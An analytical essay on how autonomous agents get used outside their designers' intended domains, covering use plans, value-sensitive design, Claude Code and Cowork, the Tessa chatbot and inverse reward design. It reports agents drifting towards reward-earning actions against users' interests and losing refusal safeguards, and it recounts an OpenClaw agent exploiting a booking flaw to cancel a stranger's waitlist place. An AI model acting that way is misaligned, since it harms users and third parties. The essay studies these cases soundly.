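# How the use of autonomous agents departs from their designers' intentions, and what value-sensitive design does about it

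## Designers' intentions, proper use and the values an agent serves

An autonomous agent is software or a robot that takes several actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and pays out a refund, and a robot that finds its own way round a warehouse. Designers build such agents with particular people and tasks in mind, but other people then use them in other settings and for other tasks. Such use is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it turns a useful product into a bad one. Value-sensitive design (VSD), an approach to technology that dates from the 1990s, offers designers methods for considering what matters to the people a product will affect.

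The designer builds the agent, the deployer puts it into use in an organisation or a product, and the user gives it tasks or is affected by its actions. One firm may fill all three roles, but often the parties do not know one another. The agent's intended domain is the set of users, tasks and conditions for which the designer built and tested it.

In an invented case, a software company builds a coaching agent to get healthy office workers to walk more. The agent reads each worker's step count from a wristband, checks their calendar, sets a daily step target, books short walks into free slots, sends reminders, and raises the target after a good week. It does all this without asking permission, though a worker can pause it. The company tests it on healthy desk workers, and employers offer it only to staff who have declared themselves fit for exercise. Later, a heart rehabilitation clinic adopts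 the same agent for patients recovering from heart attacks, a group the company never had in mind.

### The use plan and proper use

*Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes, 2003) argues that design starts from users' goals, whereas engineers usually describe it as a step from required functions to an object that performs them. On this account, the designer first works out a use plan, an ordered series of actions that will achieve the user's goal, at least one of which involves handling the object. The plan for a blow-dryer is roughly to plug it in, switch it on, move the warm air over wet hair and switch it off. The designer then describes the object the plan requires, and communicates the plan through manuals, training, demonstrations, advertisements or the object's shape.

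The designer bases the plan on beliefs that its actions suit the goal, that the physical circumstances will support them, and that the users have the necessary skills. For an agent, these beliefs come close to describing the intended domain. The invented company believes that more steps mean better health, that its users sit at desks within reach of a pavement, and that they can tell tired legs from a warning sign. All three beliefs may be false for a heart patient.

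An agent also changes who carries out the plan. The person with the blow-dryer performs every step and can stop at any of them. The office worker only has to wear the wristband, keep the calendar up to date and go for the walks, while the software chooses the target and the timing. People who carry out so little of the plan themselves will probably have fewer chances to notice that its assumptions no longer hold. For agents, it therefore helps to read "use plan" broadly, as the designer's account of who is to use the agent, how, and for what purpose.

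Use that follows the designer's plan is proper, whether or not it is sensible. Improper use can be sensible, as when one of the two philosophers successfully soothed a baby with the drone of a blow-dryer, a use no manufacturer had planned. It can also be irrational, like drying one's hair in the shower. Proper use can still go wrong if the plan is less safe or less effective than its designer thought. Vermaas and Houkes also distinguish users who misread a plan from those who understand it and deliberately depart from it. Clearer communication may help the first group, but it will do little to stop the second, for whom a designer would need some physical obstacle.

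Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, gives a partly social reason for the designer's plan to have special standing. Modern societies divide labour between professional designers and everyone else, and their customs and laws, such as warranties, favour the professionals' plans even where an amateur's plan works very well. With that standing comes a duty to make the plan known to users. Houkes imagines a driver who trades in an old car for the same model with a catalytic converter, keeps filling it with leaded petrol, and ruins its performance. She has used the car incorrectly only if she had some way of knowing that the plan had changed. Similarly, the company in the invented case can hardly blame the clinic for improper use if it never told anyone that the plan left heart patients out.

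Houkes also treats "designer" as a role that anyone can take on. Gardeners who discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables, and told other gardeners, were designing, although they invented no new product. If the clinic's nurses write a leaflet explaining how patients should use the coaching agent during recovery, they have constructed and communicated a use plan, which makes the clinic a designer even though it did no programming. The clinic does not have the company's test results, which would not cover these new users anyway.

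### Intended, embodied and realized value

A use plan describes what to do with a thing, but not what good the thing does. In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished three senses in which an AI system can have a value. The intended value is the one the designer aims for. The embodied value is the one the design delivers when used properly, because the designer made it to do so. The realized value is the one that actual use brings about.

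Embodied value is a separate category because designers' intentions and actual outcomes are both poor tests of a design. A designer can intend safety and build something dangerous. Outcomes are known only once a system is running, and they may result more from misuse or bad luck than from the system itself. A single fatal crash, for example, does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe. Van de Poel therefore sets two conditions for a system to embody a value. Its designers must have designed it for that value, and using it must be conducive to the value because they designed it that way.

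A sea dike meets both conditions and so embodies safety, because engineers build it to protect people from floods and it does protect them. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue, even if someone uses it to commit murder, because nobody designed it for killing and killing is not part of its use plan. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it does not serve the patient's well-being even though its designers meant it to.

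These terms distinguish two ways in which outcomes can depart from what designers want. In the first, the design does not embody the intended value, so the product fails to deliver the intended benefit even when people use it as planned. In the second, the design is sound, but someone uses it differently, and the realized value departs from the embodied one. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied van de Poel's three terms to 43 papers on trustworthy AI from two AI ethics conferences. It found that these papers noted discrepancies between intended and realized values but explained them only superficially, as "design flaws" or "unintended consequences", and neglected the structural barriers behind them, such as who has the power to decide which values count.

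The invented coaching agent can fail in either way. Suppose it sends so many reminders that office workers mute it within two weeks and walk no more than before. The company aimed to improve health, and the workers it had in mind used the agent where they were meant to, but their health did not improve. This is the same kind of failure as the pacemaker's, and only a change to the design will fix it. Now suppose the office version works well. Workers walk more and feel better, so for them the agent embodies health. At the clinic, the software still works as built, but it raises a patient's target after a good week, as it would for anyone, and takes the patient past the level of exertion that the cardiologist allowed.

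Van de Poel treats an artefact as a physical structure together with a use plan, so the same structure under a new plan may embody different values. The assessment of the clinic therefore depends on whose plan is the standard. Under the company's plan, the clinic has used a sound design outside its domain. But the patients followed the clinic's own leaflet and came to harm, so if that leaflet is the standard, they used the agent properly and the clinic's plan is a failed design. Both descriptions are correct, but they differ on who has something to put right. Van de Poel also proposes different repairs for different mismatches, which may involve changing the use, the design or the aims.

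One objection to this account is that designers' intentions are hard to infer from a finished product, and a large team may have had several that conflict. The verdict also looks wrong in some cases. A recommender system built to serve its customers may steadily push them into echo chambers, yet on this account it does not embody the disvalue, however regularly the harm occurs, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel acknowledges the difficulty but keeps the requirement of intent, because without it a bread knife would embody killing and every object would embody all its possible misuses. He answers that once a harm recurs systematically, designers and users become obliged to redesign the system, and that a system which keeps causing the harm fails to embody the opposite value. This seems a reasonable reply about blame, but it is less help to a buyer who wants to know in advance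 what an agent will do.

The arrangements around an agent can also embody a value. For Van de Poel, a whole system, including its people and rules, embodies a value if it furthers that value because of parts that people designed to further it. In the invented case, the employers' rule that office workers must declare themselves fit for exercise helps keep them safe. The clinic adopts the software but cannot adopt this rule, since its patients are there because they could not sign such a declaration.

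### Why agents differ from dikes and knives

Many agents adapt to what they encounter, whereas a bread knife works much the same on its thousandth loaf as on its first. Adapting can help an agent keep serving its value in an unexpected situation where a fixed tool would fail. But an agent may also change until, under normal circumstances, it no longer furthers a value that it used to embody. Van de Poel uses the word "disembody" for this.

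Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that designers can encode a richer set of values in a system that makes decisions than in a simple tool, through the objectives they optimise it for and the behaviour it learns as a result. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) takes up this argument and also builds on van de Poel's account. If the argument is right, it also explains why these values are fragile, since further learning can change the behaviour that embodies them.

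Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such losses in agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They write θ for the parts of an agent that can change (its model, memory, tools and workflow), τ for the record of what it did on a task, and r for the feedback it received. An update rule f then produces the next version of the agent:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

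Designers typically choose f to improve task performance. The rule protects the other values they built in only if they add a part that does so.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from them into its memory. Nobody retrained or attacked the model. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given the strategies. The share of requests for which it produced something unsafe rose less steeply, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Asking a coding agent for harmful code is hardly proper use, so the agent lost a safeguard against misuse.

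Another of their experiments comes closer to disembodiment in van de Poel's sense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025 repeated the kind of action that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. For instance, a customer service agent may offer refunds that nobody asked for because refunds have brought good ratings. The customers are ordinary and the agent is doing its planned task. The experiment shows that such a history can affect an agent this way, but because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, it doesn't measure how often they arise in daily work. The researchers saw similar results when they simulated whole conversations.

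*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how memory can change an agent's behaviour. The agent stores episodes that earned high feedback and later retrieves those that resemble its current task, which turns behaviour that worked under particular conditions into a general habit. It is harder to establish how much of the change in a working agent comes from memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies agents that keep a memory over many unrelated tasks, warns that the tasks themselves shift during a long deployment and that measured risk can also rise in agents without memory.

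The invented coaching agent could change in the same way even if it stays in the office and is used only by the workers the company intended it for. Suppose it learns from a rating that workers give at the end of each day. They give better ratings when they meet their target, and they meet low targets more often than high ones. Over some months the agent lowers the targets, the ratings rise, and people go back to walking as little as they did at the start. The agent embodied health when it was released, but it no longer does.

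### Value-sensitive design

VSD came out of research on computing and its users, and is based in Batya Friedman's group at the University of Washington. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, date its development from the mid 1990s and describe it as an approach that accounts for human values systematically throughout the design process, using repeated conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. They define a value as whatever matters to people in their lives, above all what matters morally. The early definition lacked this moral emphasis and covered whatever a person or group considers important in life, which would include a fondness for morning tea. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, report evidence that people found the term "value" elusive.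 The lab's introductory page, *About VSD*, distinguishes the designers' own values, the values that the technology explicitly supports, and the values of its stakeholders. These categories identify whose values are at stake, whereas van de Poel's terms describe how far a value has progressed from intention to effect.

Direct stakeholders use a system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it but rarely or never use it. Designers who think only of users will miss the indirect stakeholders. In the invented office, the workers with wristbands are direct stakeholders, and the colleague who answers their telephones during the walks is an indirect one. At the clinic, the patients are the direct stakeholders, and the indirect ones include a husband who watches his wife set out on a longer walk than her doctor advised and the cardiologist who has to treat her if it goes badly.

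## How users and deployers take agents beyond their planned uses

Agents leave their intended domains because of what users, deployers and sellers do. Users may find new tasks for an agent, or let it do more without asking than its designer assumed. A deployer may give it a new purpose and new users, as the clinic does in the invented case. Sellers may advertise uses that the product does not support, and people who believe the advertisement then use the product wrongly. When users adopt a technology for purposes of their own that its designer did not plan, the practice is called appropriation. The term implies no blame, and designers have sometimes welcomed the practice.

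### New tasks: from Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 as a tool for programmers. It works in a terminal, a window for typed commands, where it reads and edits files and runs programs until it has finished a task or needs to ask something. Developers used it to write code, as intended, but according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) they soon began using it "for almost everything else". In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, listed uses such as researching holidays, building slide decks, cleaning up email, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive and controlling an oven. *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) mentions people with no programming background who used it to book theatre tickets and file taxes.

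These uses worked because Claude Code could always do more than the work it was planned for. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, calls it a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, since it can help with anything that code or typed commands can achieve, provided the user knows what they are doing. Someone who has Claude Code sort a folder of receipts relies on abilities that Anthropic built and tested for programmers, so the new use is more likely to work than one that relies on a side effect no engineer tried to get right, such as soothing a baby with the noise of a blow-dryer. The main obstacle was the terminal, which put off many people who did not write code. Even so, marketing and data staff at Anthropic began using Claude Code instead of the company's ordinary chat product, and the company saw the same pattern among its customers.

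Anthropic responded in January 2026 with Cowork, which is built on the same foundations as Claude Code but needs no terminal. The user gives it access to a folder and sets a task, and the agent plans the work and carries it out. In Houkes's terms, the users had already done some of the designing, like the gardeners with their beer, by working out a use plan and showing that it succeeded. Anthropic then adopted the plan, built a product around it and communicated it to everyone else, which turned a departure into proper use. The new use has since become central to the business. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) records that the company merged Cowork with its chat product for individual subscribers in September 2026 and for large organisations in October.

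For *How people are using Claude Cowork* (July 2026), Anthropic sampled 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May. An automated classifier sorted them into 20 kinds of work. The largest category, at 33.4%, was business process and operations, which covers jobs such as pulling scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting followed at 16.4%, then software development (8.7%), the running of software systems (7%), research (6.4%), data analysis (5.8%), document processing (4.1%) and sales (4%). Legal and compliance work made up 1.3%. The largest category was so large partly because there were no separate labels for marketing, finance or human resources. Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it sampled per hour, so the figures are shares of a sample and do not measure growth.

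Roughly one Cowork session in six was software work, although Anthropic made Cowork for other tasks and already sold Claude Code for programming. People also kept using Claude Code for work other than programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes Cowork's release. Writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20% of sessions over those months. Some of that analysis may well have been part of a programmer's job, but users did not divide neatly between the two products.

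Cowork's use plan is deliberately open. Anthropic released the product early to learn what people would do with it, and encouraged them to "try things you don't expect to work". Hardly any use is improper under such a plan, and users have to judge where the product stops being reliable. Anthropic did warn that the agent could delete files if told to and might misread an instruction. Nolan reports that the company later added protection against deletion, after a user accidentally removed files.

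### Wider latitude

Users can also keep to the planned task but change how much the agent does unsupervised. Claude Code's original settings required approval before each action, but users could switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much they let it do without approval.

The researchers used two sources. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) made through the company's public interface for developers. This sample covered thousands of customers' products, but the researchers saw each action in isolation. The second was Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified the data so that nobody had to read users' conversations.

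People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent take every action without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

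This reading is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they first appear. Claude sorted a large sample of them by cause and found that users most often wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are steering the work, not necessarily looking out for harm. The researchers add that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. There may also be a selection effect, because people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are keen users and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

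Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few percentage points. Sampling by call inflates software's share, because programming takes many small steps. A programmer can check an agent's work by running the code, comparing it with the old version and having someone review it before release. The researchers point out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and sometimes as much expertise as doing the work. The habits they measured may therefore develop more slowly in other fields, or prove less safe there. The data also come from only one company's models over a few months. Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the reported 73% of tool calls with a person involved is probably too high.

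Six months later Anthropic changed the design to match how people were using it. From 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most of its paid plans no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a classifier checks the actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The company's usage data partly explain the decision. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. They seem to have considered plans more carefully than individual actions, which suggests that the step-by-step approval the designer had relied on provided little oversight.

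In October Anthropic announced that the same default would extend to most of its Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming. So a way of working that developed among people who could test the results is spreading to users who often can't. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A new purpose: the case of Tessa

In 2023, Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, gave dieting advice. It was an agent only in a limited sense because all it could do was send messages, but it sent them without a person's approval.

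Researchers in psychology and psychiatry designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Their existing online course, Student Bodies, worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants, but moderators were too expensive to provide for large numbers of people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers gave part of the moderator's role to Tessa, which ran on a platform owned by the company X2AI, also known as Cass. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight scripted conversations on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, exercise and critical comments. The intended users were women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. When screening people for their trial, the researchers excluded anyone who seemed to have a disorder already and told her how to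 reach the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had also funded the work.

Even with a script, the designers had to watch Tessa closely. Early on, one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa congratulated her on recognising her great qualities. The team reviewed transcripts every month, covering more than 52,000 user comments, and rewrote unsuitable replies. In the last 26,305 lines they found only a few minor errors. They also ran a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more (by about a fifth of a standard deviation) among women with access to Tessa than among those on a waiting list. Their odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder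 were about twice as high. The two groups did not differ in depression or anxiety. Tessa was well tested by the standards of consumer software, but the results applied only to this script and this group of women.

NEDA put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. In a statement published by the news outlet Cheddar, the charity described it as a programme for people at risk and "not a replacement for treatment". According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass upgraded its systems later in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, which allowed Tessa to give replies nobody had written in advance.

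Tessa's role also changed. On 31 March 2023 NEDA told its helpline staff and volunteers that it would close the service and move towards AI-assisted technology, meaning Tessa. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, and that many of them were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, said Tessa was not an open-ended tool offering "a listening ear", as the helpline perhaps had. The people her team had screened out and sent to the helpline would now find Tessa in its place. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate but might have become conflated when the charity announced them. She added that the charity had not meant to suggest the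 chatbot could offer the same human connection.

In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell said this advice might sound harmless to most people, but a focus on losing weight worsens the illness. She sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa down within a day, on 30 May.

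The parties never agreed on who had approved the change. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that NEDA first blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. Thompson then said Cass had never told NEDA about the upgrade, while Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered it. The upgrade also does not explain all of the problems. In October 2022 the chatbot advised the head of another eating disorders charity to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said those words came from the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied this. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) doubt that Tessa was ever purely scripted, since it used an AI algorithm to judge the mood of a user's message. They also argue that nobody can assume a chatbot's results still hold after a software upgrade.

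The new software probably caused more of the documented damage than the new role did. Calorie targets would have been bad advice for the women in the original trial too, and NEDA withdrew Tessa at about the time it was due to replace the helpline. The new role made the same fault more dangerous, because it sent people who were already ill to a programme whose designers had excluded them. The published complaints show what Tessa could tell a patient, but they came from professionals who were trying it out, so it is unknown how many patients received such advice.

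### Promises in marketing

Advertisements help communicate a product's use plan, so people who use the product as advertised have not misused it, even if it fails them.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied how companies market AI agents and how people fare when using them. They reviewed the marketing of 102 products and sorted the advertised uses into operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides or websites, and doing research that leads to advice. They then had 31 people try two general-purpose agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each participant attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants had 20 minutes for each task and talked through what they were doing.

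Most participants completed their tasks reasonably well, and many were impressed. One said the slides would have taken them weeks. But Shome and colleagues had picked tasks they knew to be simple, and 14 of the 31 participants still ran into at least one operational error. Operator often got stuck on presentation websites, possibly because they block automated visitors, and it generally froze without showing an error message. Some participants did not notice that it had failed, or suspected that they had made a mistake themselves.

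The researchers describe five barriers. People could not tell what the agents were able to do or how much detail to give them, so they agonised over the first instruction. The agents relied on people's trust before giving them reason for it, for example by asking for account passwords. They did not adjust to how closely each person wanted to be involved, and they buried the important steps in long logs. They were also poor at recognising their own limits, and Manus, for instance, recommended courses that did not exist. When Operator asked people to take over the screen to log in, some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me".

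This only moderately supports the charge that marketing promises too much. Shome and colleagues did not test the 102 products against the products' own claims, and the two agents they did test mostly managed the work. The participants were relatively young Americans, all new to agents. Both agents have had time to improve, and OpenAI has since absorbed Operator into ChatGPT. Better software may not fix how little the participants knew about their own part in the work. They had a fair idea of what result to expect, but had to learn by trial and error when to step in, what to hand over and how to recover from a mistake. The researchers expect some of these problems to fade with experience, but think delegation and recovery will remain problems for any agent that acts on a person's behalf.

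### When unplanned use helps and when it harms

Cowork is the best argument for not restricting how people use agents. Anthropic did not foresee what its customers would want, and if it had confined Claude Code to programming, it would have lost both their discoveries and a successful product. Some evidence also suggests that people outside software occupations can do well with Claude Code. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people in software occupations achieved a success verifiable from the transcript, such as a passed test, in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations.

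Knowledge of the task made more difference. Sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with nothing to show for it in 19% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. An accountant who has never programmed can tell Claude Code exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow, and will notice when the result breaks one. Although the product wasn't built for her, she can probably use it more safely than a programmer who asks it to do his taxes. These figures come from an AI model's reading of transcripts at a company that benefits from wide use, and they don't cover what happened to the work afterwards. The unplanned uses that companies turn into products and write about are also the successful ones.

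When users give an agent a new task, the outcome depends largely on whether they can recognise a bad result and how much harm it does. A poor slide deck wastes an evening, but a failed attempt to recover the only copies of someone's wedding photos may destroy them, however well the user understands computers. The potential harm matters more when the agent has wider latitude, because the user discovers mistakes later. Auto-approval is reasonable where a person can inspect and undo the work before anyone relies on it, and reckless where the damage is the first sign of a mistake. The same applies to products that fall short of their marketing. An agent that freezes wastes twenty minutes, whereas one that recommends a non-existent course may also lose the user the course fee.

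Tessa fails on every one of these counts. Its users also had no say in the upgrade or in the closure of the helpline, whereas the people who gave Claude Code new tasks chose to do so and mostly took the risk themselves. Tessa users who were ill were badly placed to judge advice that sounded sensible. When a deployer makes the change on other people's behalf, the users' consent and good sense can't be relied on as they can with Claude Code, so someone else has to test the agent again, on the new users and with the new software. A deployer who changes an agent's purpose takes on part of the designer's role, and under some laws part of the designer's duties, but neither NEDA nor Cass appears to have repeated the trial.

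In the invented case, the coaching agent reaches the clinic through a patient's recommendation and the company's marketing. A patient who had used the agent at her office keeps wearing the wristband after her heart attack, and tells a nurse how much it helps. The nurse finds a brochure in which the company promises "healthier hearts" without mentioning that the agent was tested only on healthy staff. The clinic buys fifty licences. The first patient chose to keep using the agent herself, and could compare its targets with what she used to manage. The next fifty patients start because their clinic told them to, and most will assume that somebody there has checked the targets against their cardiologists' limits.

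## Why an agent's goals can fail in a setting its designer did not consider

At the clinic in the invented case, the coaching agent still gets people to walk more, as the company built it to do. The company chose that goal for office workers, for whom more steps were nearly always good, so it had no reason to specify when extra steps would be bad. Most stated goals have similar gaps, because designers check that a goal leads to good behaviour in the situations they think of, but not in others.

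*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers on getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Many of those papers raise concerns about what Yudkowsky called "unforeseen instantiation", the problem that people cannot anticipate every situation an autonomous agent may encounter. The review also cites an argument by Vamplew and colleagues that as an agent gains abilities, possible actions and a broader domain, good behaviour becomes harder to ensure and bad behaviour does more damage.

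Willison (2026) quotes a small example from August 2026 involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes orders through messaging apps. While working on an Australian gym's booking website, the agent found that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the waiting-list reservation of the person in first place, then told its user that they had moved up from fourth place to third. The quotation does not show what the user had asked for. But if the user asked only for a place in the class, the request did not mention the other people on the list, whom a human assistant would have respected without being told.

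### Treating the stated goal as evidence

One response is to build agents that do not treat their stated goals as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for agents that follow a reward function, a formula that scores each possible course of action. The agent chooses the course with the highest score. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours speed and scores dirt above grass. The robot then comes to a field of lava. Lava is new to Alice's terrain-recognition software, which classifies it more or less arbitrarily, so the reward function gives it an arbitrary score. If that score happens to be good, the robot drives in.

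Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it. But a reward with a lava penalty would have produced exactly the same driving on the lawns and paths she had in mind, so nothing there prompted her to add one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the reward she wrote as evidence about what she wants, to be weighed in the light of the setting she wrote it for. The agent works backwards from the stated reward to the true one:

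P(true reward | stated reward, training setting) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, training setting) × P(true reward)

The true reward is the scoring that would capture what the designer wants. The stated reward is the one she wrote, and the training setting is the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. The left-hand side is the probability that a candidate is the true reward, given the stated reward and the training setting. Because the sign ∝ means "is proportional to", the agent calculates the right-hand side for every candidate, then scales the results to add up to one.

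P(true reward), known as the prior, is the probability of a candidate before the agent takes account of what the designer wrote. The remaining term, the likelihood, is the probability that a designer who wanted this true reward would have written the stated one. Here the model assumes that designers are competent but fallible:

P(stated reward | true reward, training setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward the agent can expect to earn in the training setting by following the stated reward. β (beta) represents the designer's assumed skill at choosing a reward. If β is zero, she picks one at random, and if it is large, she almost always picks one of the best available for that setting. The formula normalizes over all the rewards she could have written.

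Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners take it to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said so. Leaving something out of a reward can be informative in the same way, but only if the designer had some occasion to include it.

### The coaching agent's calculation

Suppose the invented coaching agent earns 1 point per thousand extra steps and also measures strain on the heart. The company gave strain no weight because strain never varied among office workers. The agent considers two candidates for the true reward, one in which strain has a weight of 0 and one in which each unit of strain subtracts 5 points. At first it gives each a probability of one half.

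In the office, the reward leads to the same walks with or without the strain penalty. A company that cared about strain therefore had no more reason to write the penalty than a company that did not care, so reading the company's reward leaves the weights of 0 and −5 equally likely.

At the clinic, strain does vary. For one patient, the agent can choose plan A, which adds 2,000 steps and no strain, or plan B, which adds 4,000 steps and one unit of strain.

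| How the agent scores the plans | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Strain has a weight of 0 (the stated reward) | 2 | 4 |
| Strain has a weight of −5 | 2 | −1 |
| Average, with equal probabilities | 2 | 1.5 |

An agent that takes the stated reward literally picks plan B, which scores 4 points to plan A's 2. The uncertain agent picks plan A, which scores 2 points to plan B's 1.5.

The result would be different if the company had tested the agent on people who faced the same choice between plans A and B. Take β as 1, and suppose the company could only write a reward with the penalty or one without it. If the company cared about strain, leaving out the penalty would lead the agent to plan B, worth −1 to the company, and including it would lead to plan A, worth 2. The company would then leave the penalty out with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e²), or about 5%. If it did not care about strain, it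 would gain 4 points by leaving the penalty out and 2 by including it, so it would leave it out with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 88%. An agent that finds no penalty in its reward can then put the probability that strain matters at only 5%, since 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.881) ≈ 0.05. Plan B now has an expected score of about 3.7, and the agent chooses it. The company wrote the same reward in both versions, but the agent is cautious only in the one where the tests gave the company no chance to notice the problem.

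Averaging the scores, as in the table, is the simplest way to use these probabilities, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise against it. An agent that averages makes the same choices as one that is certain of the average reward, which here means a strain weight of −2.5. If a third plan offered 6 thousand steps and one unit of strain, the agent would expect 3.5 points and choose it over plan A, despite the even chance that the strain does serious harm. Their own agent draws a set of candidate rewards and chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. The third plan then scores 1, so the agent chooses plan A.

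A worst-case rule also needs a baseline, because rewards are relative. One option is to give the starting position a value of zero under every candidate reward function, so that a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. This suits a robot beside a lava field, but staying put has drawbacks for a patient in rehabilitation, who is meant to be getting stronger.

### Where the model works and where it fails

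Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated world of squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added 5% lava. In the easy version, the robots had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. The robot that reasoned about the true reward avoided lava better than the one that followed the stated reward literally. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched gave different readings for lava, one registering it as grass and the other as the target. It headed for a target that both sensors identified as one.

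In the harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the stated reward used these numbers directly, the results were nearly as good as before. Every method did much worse when the designer first trained software to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, then attached the reward to those labels. The software could label a lava square as the target before the robot had any chance to be cautious.

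An agent can therefore avoid a danger that nobody named if the danger looks different in its data. If the coaching agent's wristband recorded heart rhythms, a patient's readings might fall outside anything seen in the office, and the agent could hold back even though the company never defined strain. But the agent in the invented case reads only step counts and calendars. In that data, plans A and B differ only in the number of steps, so the agent has no weight to be uncertain about and will choose plan B as confidently as the literal agent.

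The model depends on other assumptions that a real product may not meet. The agent needs an accurate description of the training setting, and the rewards it considers must include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use only rewards that are weighted sums, which could not express a cardiologist's view that exertion is good up to a limit and dangerous beyond it. They also assume that designers make random mistakes, but a team of fit young engineers might well overlook the same thing every time. Their method also requires the agent to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which takes a lot of computation in a complicated world. Many current agents receive their goals in ordinary language, with no weights to reason about, so for them the model is more a way of thinking about omissions than a component that can be used as it is.

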